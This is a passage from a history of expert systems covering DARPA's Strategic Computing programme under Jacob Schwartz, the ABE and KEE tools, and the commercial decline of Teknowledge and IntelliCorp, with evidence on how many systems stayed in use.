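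Jacob Schwartz, a computer scientist at New York University who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, had given a reason to expect this. In an essay that year, *The Limits of Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that AI had not yet found any "unifying principles of self organization" that would let a program arrange its own knowledge for many different fields. Expert systems had become useful by narrowing AI's traditional goals, and they blurred the distinction between applying such principles and "clever specialized programming". If their success came from the programming, a working system in medicine was no evidence that the same method would work in a cockpit. Schwartz concluded that researchers might have to build many separate systems, each for a type of reasoning specialised enough to allow an efficient solution.

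The inference engine had always been easier to reuse than the knowledge. EMYCIN was a shell made from MYCIN, and inference engines later moved easily from expert systems to the rulebooks of banks and government agencies. Schwartz objected that nothing comparable existed for the knowledge, and DARPA's experience supported him. Roland and Shiman write that the programme's applications came to rely on "domain-specific software", which was custom-built and much less powerful than the planners had expected. They conclude that no company could have built a generic expert system at the time.

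### How many systems stayed in use

The best-known evidence that expert systems worked is *The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988), a book of case studies by Feigenbaum, Pamela McCorduck and Penny Nii. According to the Los Angeles Times review, the book left little doubt that AI was dramatically changing how some major American corporations, such as American Express, worked. But its subtitle describes "visionary companies" making "huge profits", and cases chosen on that basis can't show how common such successes were.

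Harmon estimated in his newsletter's annual review, *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (Cutter Information Corp., 1990), that several hundred medium-sized to large expert systems were in use in the United States, along with several thousand smaller ones for tasks such as help desks and equipment repair. He relied on conversations and on figures from vendors, many of whom had become reluctant to share them, and admitted that his method was "less than scientific". His past estimates had usually been a little high. Even if this one was off by a factor of two, many systems would still have been in use during the supposed winter.

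Harmon's sales figures are less encouraging. VP-Expert, a $249 shell for personal computers, had sold some 60,000 copies by the end of 1989, many times the number of systems in use. Schools had bought a large share of them, and many other buyers only wanted to learn about the technology. Sales of medium-priced shells rose from about 3,500 in 1988 to 4,500 in 1989, short of the 7,000 he had forecast. He still expected 1991 and 1992 to be even better than 1990.

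By 2018 Harmon had changed his mind. He told the Computer History Museum that the idea of every company running several expert systems "hasn't panned out" and that thirty years had not produced the demand. Lenat and Friedland disagreed. Lenat blamed tools that were too hard to use, and Friedland blamed managers who picked the wrong markets. Harmon's explanation is more convincing for large, general-purpose shells, since companies that sold them to very different kinds of customers all declined at about the same time. The later trade in business rules suggests there was demand for simpler programs.

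Expert systems also became less visible, even where they were still in use. Senator counted the word "expert" in the titles of six of the 30 papers at the 1989 conference on deployed AI applications, and in only one of 17 in 1995. But titles are a poor guide to use. American Express stopped talking about its Authorizer's Assistant while the system was still running, and Stark attributed the silence to the industry's interest in newer methods such as neural networks. Senator concluded that people came to see expert systems as a failed technology while ordinary software was absorbing their techniques. Oracle, for example, added rule processing to its databases.

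*Early Expert Systems*, a 1995 study by Grandon Gill in *MIS Quarterly*, traced commercial expert systems built before 1988. By 1992 only about a third of them were still in active use. Gill found that most of the others had been abandoned for reasons that were neither technical nor economic. Often users had never accepted the system, the company's priorities had changed, or the developers had left and nobody took over the maintenance.

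## The end of Strategic Computing and the fate of Stanford's laboratory and companies

Commercial firms built expert systems for one client at a time, but DARPA paid for two attempts at a generic expert system. In February 1984 Ronald Ohlander, who managed the agency's AI research, invited proposals and chose six of the fifty he received. Stanford was to explore new architectures for expert systems, and four other contractors were to work on knowledge acquisition, on explaining conclusions and on reasoning under uncertainty. Teknowledge was to build a tool for creating new expert systems. Lynn Conway, whom DARPA had hired to carry out the Strategic Computing plan, insisted on a second project of this kind, so Ohlander added IntelliCorp. Three of the seven contracts went to Feigenbaum's university and the two companies he had helped found. Roland and Shiman thought it remarkable that DARPA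 had received no better proposals.

### ABE and the new KEE

Teknowledge's tool was called ABE, and DARPA budgeted $1.8 million for its first two years. A large military application would need several expert systems and ordinary programs to work together, and ABE was meant to connect them. Hayes-Roth, the company's chief scientist, compared it to the neocortex, the part of the brain that organises the activity of the rest. ABE included a "blackboard", a shared database through which separate modules communicate. In a pilot's assistant, for example, the module monitoring the aircraft could post that fuel was low, and the mission-planning module could read this and look for a shorter route. Programmers could then write the two modules independently, as long as both could use the blackboard.

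IntelliCorp received $1.3 million to extend KEE. The new version was to compare hypothetical situations, make plans and justify its conclusions. It was also to include "truth maintenance", which records the assumptions behind each conclusion so that the program can withdraw the conclusion if an assumption proves false. Researchers had worked on all these features before, but nobody had combined them in one program. IntelliCorp also had to help other Strategic Computing contractors use the tool. A second DARPA order, worth $2.8 million between 1985 and 1989, paid for a planning language and for work on military applications.

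Allen Sears, the naval officer who supervised both projects, rarely visited the companies and relied mainly on meetings every six months. Neither company had come close to building a generic expert system by 1986, but Sears thought they had made enough progress to continue. That October he asked for $5.4 million for another two years of ABE, and DARPA renewed both contracts even though its budget was under pressure.

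### Schwartz's review

When Jacob Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office in September 1987, he was already convinced that expert systems owed their success to clever programming. He also doubted that the agency had enough money to steer a technology's development. An IBM official had told him that the company spent a billion dollars a year just to keep up with Japanese mainframes, about as much as Strategic Computing spent in ten years. Schwartz compared the programme to a swimmer struggling against the current towards a chosen destination. He wanted DARPA to act like a surfer, watching for technologies that were already advancing and funding them.

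He believed that AI was possible in principle but lacked both computing power and fundamental ideas, and that a crash programme could not produce the ideas. He said that however hard you beat the galley slaves, "you are not going to row to the moon." This was a reasonable objection to the generic expert system, which nobody knew how to build, but it was less fair to projects that were improving steadily by known methods. When researchers at Carnegie Mellon University showed him their measured progress in speech recognition, navigation and language processing, he replied that he "didn't see any new ideas", but he still raised the budget for speech recognition.

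Richard Fikes, who led IntelliCorp's research, remembered Schwartz's first review on the West Coast as "Kafkaesque". Schwartz sat at one end of a hotel dining hall while each contractor stood alone at the other, with at most fifteen minutes to justify the project. Feigenbaum thought Schwartz treated him fairly, and the two stayed on friendly terms. Schwartz let the contracts for ABE and KEE continue but refused to fund them in full or renew them. The companies had to deliver whatever they could by the end of fiscal 1990.

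The office's budget for AI and robotics fell by about a third, from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Funding for expert systems rose from $3.6 million in 1986 to $5.2 million in 1988, but Schwartz cut it to $3 million by 1990. He moved some of the money to newer approaches such as neural networks. Craig Fields, then the agency's deputy director for research, wanted even deeper cuts.

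Popular accounts of the AI winter tend to leave out that DARPA soon restored much of its AI funding. Robert Simpson, one of DARPA's AI managers, compiled a list of more than eighty AI systems in operation or at the prototype stage, and persuaded Fields to restore much of the basic AI budget for 1991. Barry Boehm, who succeeded Schwartz in November 1989, had been sceptical of AI himself. After visits from Feigenbaum and other leading researchers, he decided the field might not survive without DARPA and restored the money Schwartz had cut. The worst of the cuts therefore lasted only two or three years, although DARPA never resumed its support for the two tools.

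### What DARPA got for its money

Teknowledge delivered ABE late and without much of what it had promised. Hayes-Roth concluded that, for the time being, developers would have to use their own intelligence to fit the components together, the job he had wanted ABE to make easier. Developers still used ABE to prototype a system that simulated naval campaigns for the Pacific Fleet, and to model and assemble the Pilot's Associate.

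Teknowledge could not sell ABE commercially, partly because it was written in Lisp. General Motors, a major investor, wanted the company's expert systems in C, but Teknowledge's second DARPA contract did not allow it to spend the money on translating ABE. In its 1983 plan for Strategic Computing, DARPA had promised to support C because the language was so widely used. Teknowledge eventually made ABE compatible with C at its own expense.

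IntelliCorp built a prototype called OPUS, which according to Fikes included "substantial portions" of what DARPA had asked for. Later versions of KEE adopted OPUS's handling of hypothetical situations, its record of the reasons for each conclusion and its better rule system. Fikes left in October 1987, a month after Schwartz took office. Without him, the researchers worked on separate parts that nobody integrated. The resulting product, World KEE, sold to a limited number of customers, mostly in Europe.

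Schwartz's decision made it harder to finish either tool, but it probably did not prevent a generic expert system. Both companies had worked on the problem for about three years without a breakthrough before he arrived. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Fikes and Garvey, 2020), a history of DARPA's role in the field, still lists KEE and ABE among the useful shells that the programme supported. Fikes was describing his own work, but a shell could be useful to builders without being generic.

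DARPA had more success with expert systems designed for a single task. One called FRESH monitored the readiness of the navy's ships in the Pacific and helped allocate them to assignments. By 1987 it took ninety minutes to do work that had taken the fleet's staff about fifteen hours. The staff could question it in ordinary English through a program with a vocabulary of about 5,000 words. Another system, DART, planned military transport, and in 1990 the army used it to move a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART's contribution to the Gulf War justified everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI, but give no figures to support it.

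Speech recognition also improved quickly. In January 1986 Carnegie Mellon demonstrated a system that recognised 250 words spoken continuously by any speaker. By the autumn of 1989 the Sphinx system recognised 1,000 words with 94% accuracy at close to the speed of speech. Roland and Shiman say the speech programme eventually exceeded its original goals, which included a vocabulary of 10,000 words. But around 1990 its manager was still hoping to handle 5,000 words of spontaneous speech by 1993, so the 10,000-word vocabulary may have required more careful speech.

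The other applications did worse. Schwartz cancelled the autonomous vehicle, whose vision software had fallen well short of its goals. The Pilot's Associate performed impressively in a March 1988 demonstration, but DARPA then ordered the air force to turn it into a low-risk product for an existing aircraft. The contractor fell back on conservative technology, and no such system was in operational use by the end of the 1990s.

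### From machine intelligence to fast computers

Schwartz wanted to take advantage of the rise of parallel computing, in which many processors work on a problem at once. Strategic Computing had originally paid for parallel machines because AI programs seemed to need them. Stephen Squires, who ran that part of the programme, came to treat speed as a goal in itself and aimed for a trillion operations per second. Many scientific calculations divide easily among processors, but in most AI programs of the time each step of reasoning depended on the one before, so they gained much less from the new machines.

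In 1989 Squires drafted a plan for a second phase of Strategic Computing. The plan still listed machine intelligence as an aim, but classified it as software instead of giving it its own layer in the programme's pyramid. DARPA never released the plan. By then it had stopped publishing annual reports on Strategic Computing, and in 1990 Fields, now the agency's director, did not mention the programme by name in his budget testimony to Congress.

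In December 1991, Congress approved a government-wide programme for high-performance computing, which took over much of Squires's work. Its showcase problems, such as predicting the climate and designing new drugs, came from science and engineering. Strategic Computing formally ended on 30 June 1993, and Roland and Shiman write that "only the accountants noticed". They criticise DARPA for never giving Congress a proper account of what the billion dollars had bought.

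### Teknowledge

Teknowledge was in trouble before any decision by Schwartz could affect it. Tech Monitor reported that the company expected to lose about $2.9 million on sales of $20.5 million in the year to 30 June, apparently 1987, because the market for expert system software was growing more slowly than it had predicted. Two quarters later, according to Tech Monitor, quarterly sales were $3.8 million, down 31%, and the loss was $6.7 million after restructuring charges. Teknowledge cut 60 of its 200 employees and closed its direct sales operation. It still had $34 million in working capital and no debt.

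Cheap competitors were part of the problem. Teknowledge had launched M.1 at $12,000, and Phillips writes that by 1988 Paperback Software was taking customers from Teknowledge with VP-Expert, which sold for $99. (Harmon's newsletter gave the price as $249.) Teknowledge thought VP-Expert was too similar to its own program and sued. Competition also forced Teknowledge to price its next product, Copernicus, at 35% of what it had planned.

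Moving to C did not save Teknowledge. Phillips says in one chapter that it was the first major expert systems firm to give up Lisp, at the end of 1985, and in another that it was one of the firms that waited too long to do so. The first account is more specific, and it could be true of the commercial products even though ABE stayed in Lisp.

Denny Brown blamed Teknowledge's troubles on its firing of Barry Plotkin in 1987. Plotkin ran the custom applications business, which Brown told the Computer History Museum had become the company's biggest source of income, and Brown said the firing "really crippled" the group. Brown was not a neutral source, since he then left to join Plotkin's new company, which Teknowledge sued. Still, losing the head of its most lucrative business probably hurt Teknowledge.

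In 1988 Teknowledge lost $10 million on revenue of $14 million, according to Phillips. It then merged with American Cimflex, which sold computer systems for manufacturing. Phillips dates the merger to around the end of 1988, Roland and Shiman to 1989. Friedland thought American Cimflex wanted Teknowledge's stock market listing, because it was a bad time for a private company to go public. The merged company kept losing money until Hayes-Roth took over in 1993, restored the old name and made it profitable by the end of 1994. DARPA was its main customer in these years. It went bankrupt in 2013.

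### IntelliCorp

IntelliCorp held out longer, partly because it moved KEE to Sun workstations and then to powerful personal computers. In 1989 it made a profit of almost $1 million on revenue of $22 million, two years after the Lisp machine market collapsed and while DARPA was cutting its AI budget. That was its last profitable year in the period Phillips covers.

In 1990 IntelliCorp bought KAPPA, a tool for object-oriented programming, and began to play down KEE. The change upset its Lisp programmers and confused customers, who stopped buying. In August 1991 Tom Kehler, the chief executive, agreed to sell the company to the software firm KnowledgeWare for $34 million, less than half its peak value of roughly $80 million. In November KnowledgeWare announced an unexpected loss and the sale fell through. Kehler lost his position, his successor left within about a year, and the finance chief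 took over. By 1999 IntelliCorp was developing business management software. Feigenbaum and Friedland told the Computer History Museum that the company closed in about 2001 or 2002.

Friedland also remembered customers who learned from IntelliCorp how to build expert systems and then set up their own groups. A large company saw no reason to depend on a "dinky little company" for a system that had become important to it. Feigenbaum regretted that the founders had not used the money from the share sales to buy other businesses, as the software company Symantec did when it moved from AI into utilities and security. He said the idea had never occurred to them.

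### Phillips's explanation

Phillips blames the decline mainly on the companies' management and business model. Their academic founders were used to winning research contracts with new technology, while corporate customers wanted a problem solved and did not much care how. Venture capitalists wanted software products, because extra copies cost almost nothing to make. But most customers could not set up an expert system without a lot of help, so the companies had to provide consulting, which can grow only by hiring more people. Writing the systems in Lisp made this worse, because customers had to connect them to databases and programs written in other languages.

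The business model is the more convincing part of this explanation. Inexperience can't account for everything, because Teknowledge hired a chief executive who had founded several companies, and IntelliCorp recruited managers from Texas Instruments. Two of their main rivals also ended up relying on services. Inference, the maker of ART, earned all of its profit from consulting between 1988 and 1990. Carnegie Group, a spin-off from Carnegie Mellon, still got 70% of its revenue from custom software in 1990 and later grew to 300 employees. Consulting could support a company of moderate size but could not produce the growth that investors had paid for in 1985 and 1986.

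Phillips adds that many AI companies depended too heavily on DARPA. The direct effect of DARPA's cuts on Teknowledge looks small, though. The $5.4 million that Sears requested for ABE came to $2.7 million a year, about 13% of the company's sales, and Teknowledge's losses began before Schwartz took office. The cuts could still have hurt the company indirectly, since other contractors used DARPA money to buy AI software.

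### The Knowledge Systems Laboratory after 1987

Schwartz's cuts seriously threatened the KSL because DARPA was one of its two largest supporters. The other, the National Institutes of Health, was outside Schwartz's control, which gave the laboratory some protection. Feigenbaum also kept his standing in Washington and later served as the air force's chief scientist. The histories and recollections of the period give no yearly budget or staff figures for the laboratory after about 1988, so it is unclear how much money it lost.

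When Fikes left IntelliCorp, he became a research professor at Stanford because he wanted more stable funding. He and Garvey later explained why the field turned to sharing knowledge between systems. Early expert systems put everything into if-then rules, which did not distinguish definitions from statistical correlations or rules of thumb. PROSPECTOR, a system for mineral exploration, partly solved this by storing categories separately. If a geologist had already reported pyrites, the program used the stored fact that pyrites are sulfides to skip the question of whether sulfides were present.

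Fikes and Garvey argue that much knowledge is stable and useful for many tasks, so system builders should be able to write it once and reuse it. To do that, they need an ontology, a shared vocabulary that defines the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them. Two navy systems, one for scheduling ships and one for repairing them, could then share a description of the fleet while keeping their own specialist rules. Researchers also developed the Knowledge Interchange Format, a common language for passing knowledge between systems that stored it differently.

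DARPA helped start and pay for this work too. The goal was more modest than the generic expert system, because builders could keep each application's own software and reuse only the knowledge it needed. They would also no longer have to start every knowledge base from nothing, as they still did with shells. But two groups using a common format could still disagree on what their terms meant, and somebody still had to write the knowledge down.
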